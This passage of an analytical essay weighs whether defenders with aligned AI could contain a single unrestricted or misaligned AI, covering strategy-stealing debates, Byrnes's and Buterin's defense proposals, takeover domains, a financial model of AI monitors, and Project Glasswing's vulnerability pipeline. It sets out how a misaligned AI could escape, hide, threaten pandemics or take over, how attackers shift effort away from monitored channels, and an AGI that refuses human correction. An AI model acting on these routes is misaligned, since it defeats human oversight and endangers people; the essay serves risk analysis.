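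A greater difficulty is that the majority has to know the minority's strategy. Taylor notes that the best way to gain resources depends on a player's circumstances, such as location, so copying the minority's actions may achieve nothing. The majority would have to copy the minority's method of choosing a plan to suit its circumstances, and Taylor leaves open how anyone could learn that by watching. Spying by the minority matters less, because the 99 groups in the proof choose independently and have no common secret to discover.

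### When one side can destroy the prize

The theorem no longer applies if a player can make the total smaller. In Christiano's example, 99 percent of agents want one thing and 1 percent want another. The minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. The majority gains nothing by making the same threat, because it has 99 percent to lose and only 1 percent to win.

In *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, gives the example of two players, A and B, who both want to win. A also cares what happens if B wins.

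| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives A a 60 percent chance of winning and otherwise makes both players lose. If A passes, B has the same three options, but the button now gives B the 60 percent chance of winning. If both pass, each has a 50 percent chance of winning.

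B would press, since pressing is worth 1.8 to B (60 percent of 3) and passing is worth only 1.5. A can foresee this, so passing is worth 1.2 to A (60 percent of 2), compared with 1.8 for pressing and 2 for surrendering. A therefore surrenders, and B wins without pressing the button. Their buttons are equally powerful, but B wins because it is willing to risk ruining everything and A is not.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that once alignment is almost completely solved, the contest is mostly unit-sum (the total is fixed, so one side's gain is the other's loss) for people who care chiefly about resources in the distant future. He allowed a few exceptions, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical process that could destroy the universe as it spread. Greenblatt may be right about the distant future, because little that happens on Earth changes the number of stars. But a pandemic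 that killed half of humanity would still be a catastrophe in the sense used here, even though it wouldn't change that number either.

### How Christiano thinks the assumption can fail

Christiano lists eleven ways strategy-stealing could fail, starting with alignment failures. If people can build very capable AI but cannot give it the goals they want, building one is a good plan only for someone who happens to share its goals. Institutions have a milder version of this problem. It may be easier to build an effective organization around a simple measure than around what people value, so organizations built around simple measures could gain influence. Christiano worries less about this, because a company of 10,000 people mostly uses its collective intelligence to earn money for its employees and shareholders.

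Humans may also fail to coordinate. Misaligned systems might have goals that are easy to state precisely, which would help them agree on a compromise and act together. The 99 human groups could each be less efficient because their members disagree about how to use any gains. Christiano thinks people have reasonable solutions, such as dividing the gains fairly, letting members veto certain uses, or holding a lottery for control. Lukas Finnveden points out in a comment that small groups have less reason to contribute to public goods but benefit just as much from what larger groups provide. A misaligned 1 percent could leave the work of preventing extinction to everyone else and put its own resources into growth.

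The assumption can also fail because of what people want. A misaligned AI might devote all its resources to gaining future influence while humans devote a tenth of theirs and spend the rest on their lives. The AI would then make about 9 percent of the total effort to gain influence, instead of 1 percent. People may also refuse to get rich by cruel or dishonest means, and Christiano says that strong scruples probably break the assumption unless the majority agrees to crush anyone who lacks them. Some values may also be easier to spread. If a simple ideology persuades people more readily than a subtle one, its supporters have a strategy that nobody else can copy.

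Humans are also physically vulnerable. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips can threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems that people need to survive. Christiano notes that AI depends on complicated infrastructure too, so humans could have the advantage instead. As a last resort, people could be frozen and revived after the danger had passed. Christiano believes this would work, but that most people would hate it and it almost certainly won't be necessary. But an attacker might not need to harm anyone physically, because if an aligned AI does whatever its owner wants, the attacker only has to change the owner's mind.

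Christiano is not very worried that reckless actors will gain an advantage by taking risks that others refuse. He thinks it is much easier to cause extinction by trying to kill everyone than by accident. His view offers little reassurance if the twentieth developer's system, or one of its users, is trying to kill everyone.

Christiano concludes that the assumption is not really true but is close enough to use as a starting point. Most readers who gave an opinion disagreed. On LessWrong, 23 readers estimated the probability that people can basically act as if the assumption were true. Their answers ranged from 5 to 75 percent, with a median of 28. They were volunteers, not a representative sample of experts, but they included several well-known alignment researchers.

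### Plans that people cannot follow

Dai's main objection, in an exchange below Christiano's post, is that users' mistakes would hold back the majority's AI. Christiano wanted AI that serves its users' short-term preferences and leaves them in control, because a system that pursues its own idea of their long-term good may stop listening to them. But those users may not realize that a technology takes years to develop, or that some location will become important. A misaligned AI has no such users to defer to, and can plan decades ahead with superhuman skill.

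Christiano replied that Dai was reading "short-term preferences" too narrowly. The user could ask the AI to gain whatever resources will be useful later and keep them under the user's control, rather than give it an instruction such as "start a car company". The AI would then apply everything it knows about which resources are worth having. If the user learns that rival systems are collecting more useful resources, the user will want the AI to collect those too.

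Dai answered with an analogy to playing chess against a superhuman AI. A player can see that the opponent keeps getting better positions and still have no idea what to do about it. The only remedy is to let another chess program choose every move, regardless of how the player would like to win. Christiano had already said he would not have time to continue.

His reply shows that an AI can serve its user without waiting for detailed orders, but not how the user can remain in control of a plan that no human understands. Dai is right that these two aims conflict. A developer who shows restraint by requiring a person to understand and approve each important action has chosen a slower system, while the twentieth developer may let its AI make every decision.

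### A small difference in growth

*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* compares humanity to an investor with $100 who mistakenly gives half to a rival firm. If the rival can triple its money every year while the investor can only double theirs, the rival's share of their combined wealth approaches 100 percent, and would do so even if the rival had started with $1.

If a minority with 1 percent multiplies its resources by *a* each year, and the majority multiplies its 99 percent by *b*, the two draw level after

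*t* = ln 99 / ln(*a*/*b*)

years.

| Minority's growth per year | Majority's growth per year | Years until they are level |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 20% | 554 |
| 25% | 20% | 113 |
| 30% | 20% | 57 |
| 200% (tripling) | 100% (doubling) | 11 |

The gap in growth rates matters far more than the starting share. If the minority's resources grow 30 percent a year and the majority's grow 20 percent, a minority that starts with 1 percent of the total draws level in about 57 years, and one that starts with 0.1 percent needs only 29 more. After 57 years, the majority has more than 30,000 times what it began with, but it can no longer overrule a minority that started with 1 percent.

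Most of the restraints that developers now discuss would not produce such a gap. A developer that refuses to help users make weapons loses few customers. Delaying each model by six months for safety tests is a bigger sacrifice, but its effect on shares does not grow if the delay stays the same length. If both sides would otherwise grow by 30 percent a year and the majority is always six months behind, the minority's share rises from 1 percent to about 1.14 percent and stays there.

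Restraints put a developer at a serious disadvantage when they reduce how much it can reinvest or how fast it can improve. A ban on using AI to design better AI or better chips would make developers who obeyed it grow more slowly each year than rivals who ignored it. Requiring a person to approve each decision would also slow growth, and the effect would increase as AI systems got faster. Spending on ordinary life can slow growth too. If humans and the misaligned AI both earn a return of 30 percent a year, but humans spend a third of theirs on living well, human wealth grows by 20 percent a year.

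The majority does not have to match the minority's growth if it can take some of the proceeds. Christiano suggests taxing those who save the most. In the example where the minority's wealth grows 30 percent a year and the majority's grows 20 percent, a yearly tax of 7.7 percent on the minority's wealth would keep its share at 1 percent indefinitely. The majority would also have time to introduce the tax, since without it the minority would still have only about 2.2 percent after ten years. At the faster rates, the minority would have 7 percent after five years. In either case, the majority has to know about the wealth and be strong enough to collect the tax.

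### Values that want only to grow

In his July 2025 talk "Can goodness compete?", Carlsmith asked whether good values would still be at a disadvantage once alignment was solved. He expects biological humans to be hopelessly uncompetitive as workers, but human values could survive that. A security guard hired to protect a child serves what the parent cares about, even though the parent doesn't do the guarding. Aligned AI could likewise do all the work and fight all the battles for people, who would then decide how to use the resources it won.

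Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of harmful competition. In an arms race, both countries would rather have fewer weapons and spend the money on something else, so both benefit from an agreement. He is fairly hopeful about such agreements, especially with better technology. The second kind involves what he calls locusts, agents that value growth and consuming resources for their own sake, and no such agreement is possible with them. A locust might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent sooner. Even an AI that wanted paperclips would object to this waste, because it could have turned that galaxy into paperclips.

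Less exotic values could also be an advantage. Carlsmith mentions agents that are willing to lie and steal, that don't mind causing suffering, or that never consider whether they are making a mistake. Over enough time, competition could favor such agents even if every AI did exactly what its operator intended.

How much locusts would gain depends on the physics of space travel, and current views on this are guesses about technology that nobody has built. A toy model in the discussion of Dai's game gives two players half a galaxy each and lets them burn resources to compete for a second galaxy. In equilibrium, each burns half of what it owns, and they still divide the second galaxy equally. Greenblatt thinks a tiny fraction of a civilization's resources would be enough to send probes at close to the maximum speed, so burning more would achieve little. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk puts the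 chance that defense has the advantage in space at about 80 percent, and estimates that ignoring locusts altogether would lose about 20 percent of the future's value.

Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of control over competition, at least to prevent locusts. That could mean forbidding anyone to create such agents, or limiting space colonization and the buildup of weapons. This frightens him, because a power able to enforce such limits could also become totalitarian or halt all progress. If he is right, the nineteen developers would have to stop the twentieth from building locusts as well as refrain from building them themselves. But because a small group of locusts would need a long time to overtake everyone else, the talk gives little support to the view that one deployment is enough for catastrophe.

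### What a 99 percent majority needs

Christiano's argument requires both sides to have similar technology. One percent of the world's computers amounts to more than 1 percent of its power if the software on them is far better, and a decisive advantage would make the other 99 percent irrelevant. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* notes that people can understand a strategy and still be unable to carry it out. People know that the Go program AlphaGo examines huge numbers of possible moves, for example, but no human player can do the same. A defender with equally good AI, however, may need to know very little about the opponent's methods, because its own system can work out equally good ones. Restrained developers therefore need to keep their models about as capable as the unrestricted one, at least for the tasks that decide the contest. Even then, the law may forbid them to use those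 models in the same way.

The argument also depends on mass destruction requiring more than a small share of the world's resources. If 1 percent is enough to kill most people, the symmetry between the groups does not help, because releasing a second pandemic, for example, would not undo the first.

Secrecy is dangerous even when the two sides have equally good weapons. If a surprise attack would win for either side, the majority still cannot attack an opponent it has not found. It also cannot tax hidden wealth or notice that an opponent's share of resources is rising. A group with 1 percent of the world's computing power might be easy to find, but one that needs only a few rented machines could stay hidden for much longer.

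When these conditions hold, a majority can outcompete an unrestricted AI over years or decades without having to switch it off or prevent all the damage it might do along the way. Christiano adds that a large coalition can also stop a minority from doing something bad, which is more direct than copying it. Taylor's theorem does not cover that option, which depends on whether the coalition notices in time and has the means and authority to act.

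## Defensive AI that obeys the law against an attacker that does not

The popular form of the containment view assumes that defenders have the means and authority to act. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told TIME in January 2024 that the contest would be "my good AI against your bad AI". He said that if an AI behaved badly, whether through poor design or someone's intent, smarter and better AIs would take it down, as police and armies do with dangerous people.

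LeCun expected the good AI to be smarter because its makers would be ahead. He wanted companies to publish their models because he thought openness would speed up progress so much that people with bad intentions would always trail behind. But a published model reaches everyone on the same day, so any head start has to come from what the well-intentioned majority adds to it, such as more computing power or better data. LeCun also cited a RAND Corporation study which found that the models of early 2024 did not make it easier to plan a biological attack, though he called future systems "a different story".

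The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have in a world of freely available AI. LeCun replied that many Americans own very powerful weapons even though the police have the legal monopoly. This is a fair answer for ordinary crime. The United States has well over ten thousand homicides a year, and society survives them because no murderer can kill more than a tiny part of the population. If one could, arresting them afterwards would be too late. So the police analogy works only if a bad AI does limited damage before good AIs respond. A defensive AI would also, like the police, have to follow rules that its attacker ignores.

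### Building the defenses first

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, would rather not rely on good AI arriving in time. In *d/acc* (2025), he restates his proposal to speed up technology selectively, favoring inventions that protect people rather than harm them and that spread power rather than concentrate it. The name stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", and the proposal covers physical security, biology, computers and information. Buterin wants defenses that work without anyone assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge".

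His example is a pandemic in 2042. Buildings filter their air, sewage monitoring finds new viruses early, and a pocket device can detect the pandemic virus the day after scientists sequence its genome. About 60 percent of people put on a mask when the device beeps and stay home when they test positive, and the disease is gone within two months. The arithmetic is plausible. Suppose each patient would otherwise infect four others. If air filters halve that to two, and 60 percent of patients then infect nobody, the average falls to 0.8 and the outbreak shrinks. Defenders don't have to find the attacker, and they can install air filters without a warrant.

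*My response to AI 2027* (2025) applies the same idea to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a misaligned AI transforms the economy and then kills humanity with biological weapons. Buterin argues that if the world's strongest AI can turn fields and forests into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters by then. More speculatively, he imagines microscopic filters inside the body, and instructions for adjusting a person's immune system as soon as anyone discovers a new pathogen.

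This is a good argument about engineering, because whatever lets an attacker build quickly should let a defender build quickly too. But a defender that obeys the law also needs someone to pay for the air filters and millions of owners to allow their installation, while the attacker takes land without asking. Such defenses also protect best against a sudden, decisive attack, and a country with excellent air filters could still lose a war to an opponent that had spent five years building robots.

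The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from AI safety researchers. They said fifty years might be enough to build all of this, but superintelligence could be about six years away, so somebody also has to slow down the dangerous technology. Buterin would start with legal liability. He would make users pay for the damage their AI causes and, because many could not afford to, the companies that deploy or develop it as well. He also suggests holding the owners of equipment liable if an AI hacks it and uses it in a catastrophic attack, which would give hospitals and power companies a reason to secure their computers. But the courts that would award damages may not survive a real catastrophe. Liability also does little to restrain militaries, which Buterin considers the most likely source of an AI disaster.

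If liability proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would keep running only if three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, all signed an approval each week. One approval would cover every chip, so the three bodies could not switch off one company and spare another. The pause would allow time to install defenses, but it would also take away most of the AI that the nineteen careful developers use to build them. The plan exempts consumer hardware, so an unrestricted system small enough to run on it would keep running.

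### What a cautious owner will not allow

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes had answered an argument like LeCun's more than a year before the interview. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) supposes that some people have powerful, well-behaved artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. He concludes that in many scenarios it could not protect the world from somebody else's out-of-control AGI.

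One reason is that an AI without scruples has more options. In an earlier post, which Max Ra quotes in a comment, Byrnes writes that an out-of-control AGI can steal resources, manipulate people and institutions by lying, and cause wars, pandemics and blackouts. It also doesn't have to get people with different aims to agree. The majority would not want to copy most of these plans, which is one of the ways Christiano thought strategy-stealing could fail.

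A defensive AI also needs its owner's trust. Suppose a company's AI reports that an unknown system is spreading through the computers of power stations, and asks for permission to break into those computers and delete the intruder. The owner has an hour to decide, which is too short to check the AI's reasoning. A misaligned AI trying to gain access to power stations would make the same request. A cautious owner would refuse, and the developers that show the most restraint are the most likely to have cautious owners.

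No careful operator would therefore authorize many of the measures that would work. A similar case is Welchia, a worm released in 2003 while another worm, Blaster, was spreading through Windows computers. Welchia entered through the same flaw, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. It did this without the owners' permission, and its traffic overloaded networks, including one that the US Navy used. A responsible security company would have decided against writing Welchia, even though any good one had the skill to do it.

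Byrnes adds that defenders have limited resources, and that in some cases the only adequate defense is to keep anyone from creating the bad AGI. He doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems, and thinks only extreme measures remain.

Somebody could forcibly prevent everyone from building AGI. That would require either a government willing to act against laboratories in other countries or a developer willing to use its own AGI aggressively, and Byrnes expects responsible people to be reluctant to do either. Alternatively, developers could build a friendly AGI that does not accept correction from humans and let it defend the world on its own judgment. It would not have to wait for permission, but if its values turned out to be slightly wrong, nobody could fix them. The remaining option is to build a massive defense system against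 all AGIs after one has caused a catastrophe, but enough people and institutions would have to survive to build it. Byrnes thinks that some of these measures may be technically possible but that people are unlikely to carry them out, and that a mistake in any of them could itself be disastrous.

Byrnes's case is strongest against defenses improvised during an emergency, and weaker against measures that owners approve years ahead, such as Buterin's filters or an ordinary software patch. Those measures would still have to hold when the attack comes, and Byrnes and Buterin mainly disagree about whether they would.

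### Permission in advance

How much a defensive AI may do depends partly on the law. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a 2025 study, considers two kinds of takeover. In one, a widely used AI gradually becomes part of the systems society depends on, then seizes them. In the other, an undeployed AI breaks out and takes over very quickly. Defenders might have years to notice the gradual kind, but only days or hours to stop the quick kind. The study sets out five legal forms for a defensive AI, which trade safety against what the public would accept.

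Existing law allows different defenders to do very different things. A security company may clean its customers' computers but not a stranger's. A software maker whose users have agreed to automatic updates can change millions of machines overnight. Police can enter computers without the owners' consent if a court allows it. In April 2021 the FBI obtained a warrant to delete hackers' back doors from hundreds of American mail servers whose owners had not removed them. Microsoft had published patches more than five weeks earlier. The FBI deleted the back doors but did not repair the flaws that had let the hackers in. An army can destroy a data center abroad, at the risk of starting a war.

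Waiting for legal permission adds to the time a defender needs. In the earlier example of a 30-day attack, the defender that lagged by 15 days was ready on day 25. If its lawyers need another week, it is ready on day 32 and loses. Courts and legislatures can remove this delay by granting permission in advance, but only for actions that somebody has foreseen. An AI with standing authority to enter any computer is also a tempting target for theft, and it would be dangerous if it turned out to be misaligned.

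### Whether losing one domain loses everything

The 2025 study also states a "single domain theorem": if control of one domain, such as computer networks, is sufficient for a takeover, a defender that loses that domain cannot prevent a takeover, even if it holds every other domain. This follows from the meaning of "sufficient", so the dispute is over whether such a domain exists.

A single weakly defended domain can greatly raise an attacker's odds of success. Suppose each of Buterin's four domains has three independent layers of defense, and each layer fails 20 percent of the time. An attacker gets through all three layers of a given domain with probability 0.2³, or 0.8 percent, and an attacker who tries all four domains breaches at least one about 3 percent of the time. If one domain instead has only a single layer, which fails half the time, that figure rises to about 51 percent.

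| Defenses | At least one domain falls | At least two fall |
|---|---|---|
| Three layers in each of four domains | 3.2% | 0.04% |
| One domain has a single layer that fails half the time | 51% | 1.2% |
| The same, with a fourth layer in each strong domain | 50% | 0.2% |
| The same weak domain, with two ordinary layers added to it | 4.3% | 0.07% |

The middle column gives the attacker's chance of success if any one domain is enough for a takeover, and the right-hand column gives it if the attacker needs two. When the attacker needs two, even a defense with one very weak domain holds about 99 percent of the time. When one is enough, adding three layers to the strong domains hardly reduces the risk, while adding two to the weak one reduces it from 51 to about 4 percent. Defenders therefore need to know which domain is weakest, and spending more on the strong ones is a poor substitute.

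None of the four domains is obviously sufficient today. An AI that controlled every computer network could do enormous damage, but people still operate power stations, drive trucks and repair cables, and they can disconnect machines. An extremely persuasive AI would have to keep millions of people convinced while others argued against it. An army of robots would be sufficient, but somebody would have to build it first, probably in factories that others could see. Each of these obstacles shrinks as machines take over more physical work, so any of the domains may become sufficient later.

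A domain can be sufficient for catastrophe without being sufficient for takeover. Biology, the usual candidate for a weak domain, is an example. An AI that killed the people who run its power supply would soon stop working unless it had replaced them, but a person who simply wants to kill doesn't face that constraint.

These figures depend heavily on the layers failing independently. If one AI model runs all three layers of a domain and misses the same attacks in each, the domain falls 20 percent of the time instead of 0.8 percent. With four such domains, each guarded by a different model, at least one falls 59 percent of the time.

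### Detection and prevention in a model of finance

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) use a mathematical model to study shared weaknesses of this kind in financial firms whose AI agents run on the same underlying model. Both are researchers at the US Federal Reserve, writing in a personal capacity. They separate reversible losses, such as an outage, from irreversible ones, such as a large payment that has already settled. They conclude that defensive AI reduces irreversible, system-wide losses only through prevention, which means removing an agent's ability to take the harmful action. Better detection and faster response reduce only the reversible losses.

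Much of this follows from an assumption that the irreversible act takes no time. If such acts occur at an average rate of Λ per year and monitoring cannot change that rate, the chance of at least one within *T* years is

1 − e^(−Λ*T*)

At 5 percent a year, that is 39 percent over ten years, however many monitors the firms have, because an alarm can go off only when the act is complete. Nagaraj and Lee recognize that detection becomes useful again if the act takes longer. For example, a bank can hold large payments for a day or require a second person to confirm them. Nagaraj and Lee classify such delays as prevention. That is reasonable, but it makes detection look less useful than it is, because holding a payment for a day helps only if somebody examines it during that day.

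In the model, better detection can increase irreversible losses. An attacker divides a fixed amount of effort between a channel the defender can monitor and an unmonitored one, where the irreversible damage happens. As monitoring improves, the attacker shifts effort to the unmonitored channel. In the numerical example, that channel's share of the effort rises from 14 percent to nearly 100 percent, and the harm through it rises from 0.15 to 0.40 in the model's arbitrary units. But harm through the monitored channel falls from about 0.93 to almost nothing, so total harm falls by more than half.

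The shift also happens only if the attacker's total effort is fixed. An attacker that can rent as much computing power as it wants at a constant price would put the same effort into the unmonitored channel however much the defender spent on monitoring, so detection would not change irreversible losses. An AI that can copy itself onto rented machines seems closer to this case than to a gang with ten members.

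In the model, prevention removes dangerous options and also makes an attack less rewarding, so the attacker tries less hard. If firms remove half of their agents' dangerous abilities, the rate of irreversible losses falls by three quarters. A trading firm can remove such abilities by setting a limit at the exchange gateway that its agents cannot exceed.

Adding more copies of the same AI monitor soon helps very little. If the copies' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of their average error cannot fall below 30 percent of a single monitor's. Ten copies reduce it to 37 percent, and a thousand reduce it to slightly above 30. Monitors built on different models make more independent mistakes, so the nineteen developers have a reason not to all use the best model.

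Nagaraj and Lee expect detection to fall further behind as attackers improve. If attackers' capability grows at a yearly rate *g* and the defender discounts future costs at a rate *r*, the total cost of keeping detection adequate is proportional to 1/(*r* − *g*). At a discount rate of 10 percent, this cost is ten times as high when attackers improve by 9 percent a year as when they do not improve. Removing a dangerous ability outright costs the same in both cases, since no attacker can use an ability that no longer exists. But this calculation treats the cost of a given amount of detection as constant. If AI made detection cheaper at the same rate as it made attackers more capable, the cost of keeping detection adequate would not rise. The model has no separate variable for improvement in the defender's AI, which the containment view depends on.

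In the model, firms neglect prevention even when it works, because each considers the harm that eventually comes back to it but ignores the harm it passes on to others. In an example with 200 connected firms, requiring each to meet a minimum level of prevention reduces expected harm across the system by 39 percent. No firm would choose that level voluntarily, whatever the others did, so mutual promises to do better would not be enough.

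Past attacks may be a poor guide to the risk. Most attackers want money and avoid the shared systems that are best protected and whose failure would bring the heaviest retaliation. An attacker who wants destruction has reason to target those systems and may not cause smaller incidents first. Nagaraj and Lee therefore want regulators to test for attacks that have never happened instead of extrapolating from past ones. This also weakens LeCun's comparison with the police, whose long record of success is almost entirely against opponents who wanted something other than general destruction.

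Nagaraj and Lee stress that none of the model's numbers comes from measurements of real attackers or markets, and an irreversible financial loss is usually far smaller than the deaths of a large part of humanity. The reasoning about acts that leave no time for a response still applies. Prevention is also easier for a bank, which decides what its own agents may do, than for the nineteen developers, who do not control the twentieth's system. They can only strengthen the defenses it meets when it gets out, by repairing software, guarding laboratories, and adding delays to payments and other irreversible actions.

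### Advantages of acting openly

Obeying the law helps defenders acquire resources, because a restrained developer can openly raise billions of dollars, sign a contract for a data center and hire experts. An escaped AI has to steal such resources or obtain them under a false identity, and every theft might expose it. If its risk of discovery is 20 percent each month, it has about a 7 percent chance of staying hidden for a year. An attack that needs only a week of preparation carries much less risk of discovery. The twentieth developer may also be an ordinary company that owns its data center and can prepare openly until it does something illegal.

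Defenders can also call on governments, which can freeze bank accounts, seize servers, and order cloud companies to disconnect customers. An attacker might forge such an order but would have trouble keeping the order in force once officials noticed.

Open cooperation is perhaps the defenders' largest advantage. A company that discovers a new kind of attack can warn everyone else, and its competitors have good reason to listen. An attacker who shares its methods with other attackers risks that one of them will inform on it. Byrnes is right that cooperation among people with different interests is slow. Caution can also get in the way of defense. During the intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, a provider's safeguards blocked a defender. But defenders can do much of the slow work before an attack. They can agree on who may disconnect which systems, keep emergency contacts up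 to date, and give trusted security teams access to models that the public cannot use.

These advantages take time to work. A defender who starts on the day of the attack will mostly be left with the options that Byrnes expects a cautious owner to refuse.

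## Project Glasswing: giving defenders the stronger model first

In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic tried to get some of this slow defensive work done early. It had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it remotely. The model found another flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

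Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). They were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own products and in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model.

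Anthropic reasoned that its restraint could not keep the capability out of other hands, because similar models would soon exist and some of their owners might not be committed to using them safely. In May, Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) added that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing such a model. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have one within six to twelve months. The next case covers how long a head start lasts.

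Anthropic hoped to lower *q*, the chance that defense fails after some other developer deploys without limits, by getting flaws fixed before a careless or malicious owner of a similar model could use them. It did not expect to lower *p*, the chance of such a deployment, so this reasoning accepts half of the weakest-link view.

Holding the model back also kept it from most defenders. About 200 organizations had access after the June expansion, while Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three levels of access to the company's strongest models for vetted security teams. The company's public models still blocked most cybersecurity work. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026)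 describes a test of 50 tasks on one of the strongest models. The safeguards stopped an unvetted user on every task and a team with the lowest level of access on 46. They never stopped a team with permission to simulate attacks, and the model completed 34 tasks for that team, as many as it did without safeguards. An attacker who got through the vetting at that level would therefore have a nearly unrestricted tool.

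### More searching helps attackers first

A better tool for finding flaws could favor either attackers or defenders if both have it. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when both sides increase their investment in the same proportion. One of their models covers zero days, vulnerabilities that a program's developers and users do not yet know about. The defender there is everyone with an interest in fixing the program.

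Let *N* be the number of vulnerabilities in the program, *A* the number the attacker finds and *D* the number the defender finds. Each side finds a random selection. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so the expected number of zero days is

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

Suppose the program has 100 flaws. If each side finds 10, the attacker can expect 9 zero days, because the two sets hardly overlap. If each side finds 50, the attacker can expect 25. Beyond that point, more effort on both sides helps the defender. If each finds 90, the attacker can again expect 9, and if each finds all 100, the attacker has none.

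Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in ground invasions. A small army leaves gaps along a border, and an attacker who concentrates its forces can break through one of them. But the border has a limited length, so a large enough army can cover all of it. The pattern doesn't hold for missile attacks on ships. If both sides double the missiles they fire, the expected number of hits doubles too, because each interceptor has some chance of missing and the defender can't fill the whole sky with them. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work.

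The model has three stated simplifying assumptions about software: the two sides' discoveries are uncorrelated, nobody adds new vulnerabilities in the meantime, and discoveries grow in proportion to effort until no vulnerabilities are left. It also implicitly assumes that a flaw is useless to the attacker once the defender has found it, though in practice somebody has to write a patch and every user has to install it.

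The first assumption is probably too pessimistic about defenders. Two sides that use similar AI models may well find many of the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this overlap favors defense, which is one reason they called the short-term effect of automated tools ambiguous.

The assumption about new vulnerabilities matters more. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that a fixed system has a finite number of flaws, but that programmers change most important software all the time. If they add 10 flaws a month and defenders remove a fifth of those present each month, the number settles at about 50. Defenders who remove two fifths a month can get it down to 25, but never to zero. AI can change both rates. Many Glasswing partners have the model check their code before release, which reduces new flaws. But The Hacker News cites work by the security companies 1Password and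 Veracode showing that AI-written patches can create new risks.

The value of a head start depends mostly on whether fixes reach users. Suppose defenders search the program with 100 flaws before the attacker has a comparable model, and the attacker later finds 50 flaws at random.

| Flaws defenders find first | Share of those they fix | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 25 |
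| 90 | 100% | 5 |
| 90 | 50% | about 28 |
| 90 | 12% | about 45 |

Defenders who find 90 flaws and fix half of them are slightly worse off than defenders who find 50 and fix them all. If defenders always fix less than half of what they find, they never reach the phase in which they gain, and every equal increase in effort by both sides leaves the attacker with more usable flaws. The 12 percent in the last row is roughly the share of reported open-source flaws that Anthropic knew maintainers had patched by November.

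### From a candidate to an installed patch

Finding flaws was the easy part. After one month, Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, the top two ratings on the industry's scale. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic also used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, which produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities. The model itself rated 6,202 of these as high or critical.

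Someone then has to verify each candidate. Anthropic hired six security firms to reproduce the problem, reassess its severity, check whether a fix already exists and write a report for the maintainers. By late May, the firms and Anthropic had assessed 1,752 of the candidates that the model rated serious. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious.

The next steps are to tell the maintainers, who are often volunteers, and wait for them to write a patch. Anthropic estimated in May that it had reported 530 serious flaws and had another 827 confirmed but not yet reported. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic noted that it was still early in the 90 days maintainers usually get before a flaw is made public, and it expected many more patches soon.

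That explanation had lost much of its force by November. On the second of that month, a public dashboard kept by Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for open-source software, counting flaws of every severity:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
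| Patched | 629 |

Not every report went through every stage, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of them straight to maintainers without the outside review. But there were two clear bottlenecks, review and patching. The firms had reviewed only 17 percent of the candidates, and maintainers had patched 12 percent of what they received.

The second figure has improved since the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in June that maintainers had fixed 97 of 1,596 flaws, or 6 percent. Known patches grew by roughly 100 a month. At that pace, clearing the remaining 4,458 reports would take more than three years, even if Anthropic sent no more. Some of those flaws are minor, and maintainers may decide not to fix them.

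Attackers can skip most of these steps. An attacker who acts on a false alarm loses one attempt, while a false alarm sent to a maintainer takes up the time of the only person who can write the patch. The attacker also doesn't have to fix 5,000 flaws, since one that works against the right target may be enough.

In October, Anthropic described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings" in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Its new service, OSS Scanner, avoids this bottleneck by sending the model's reports, without human review, to maintainers who ask for them. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service only for projects that already keep up with their serious reports, and concedes that many projects are overwhelmed.

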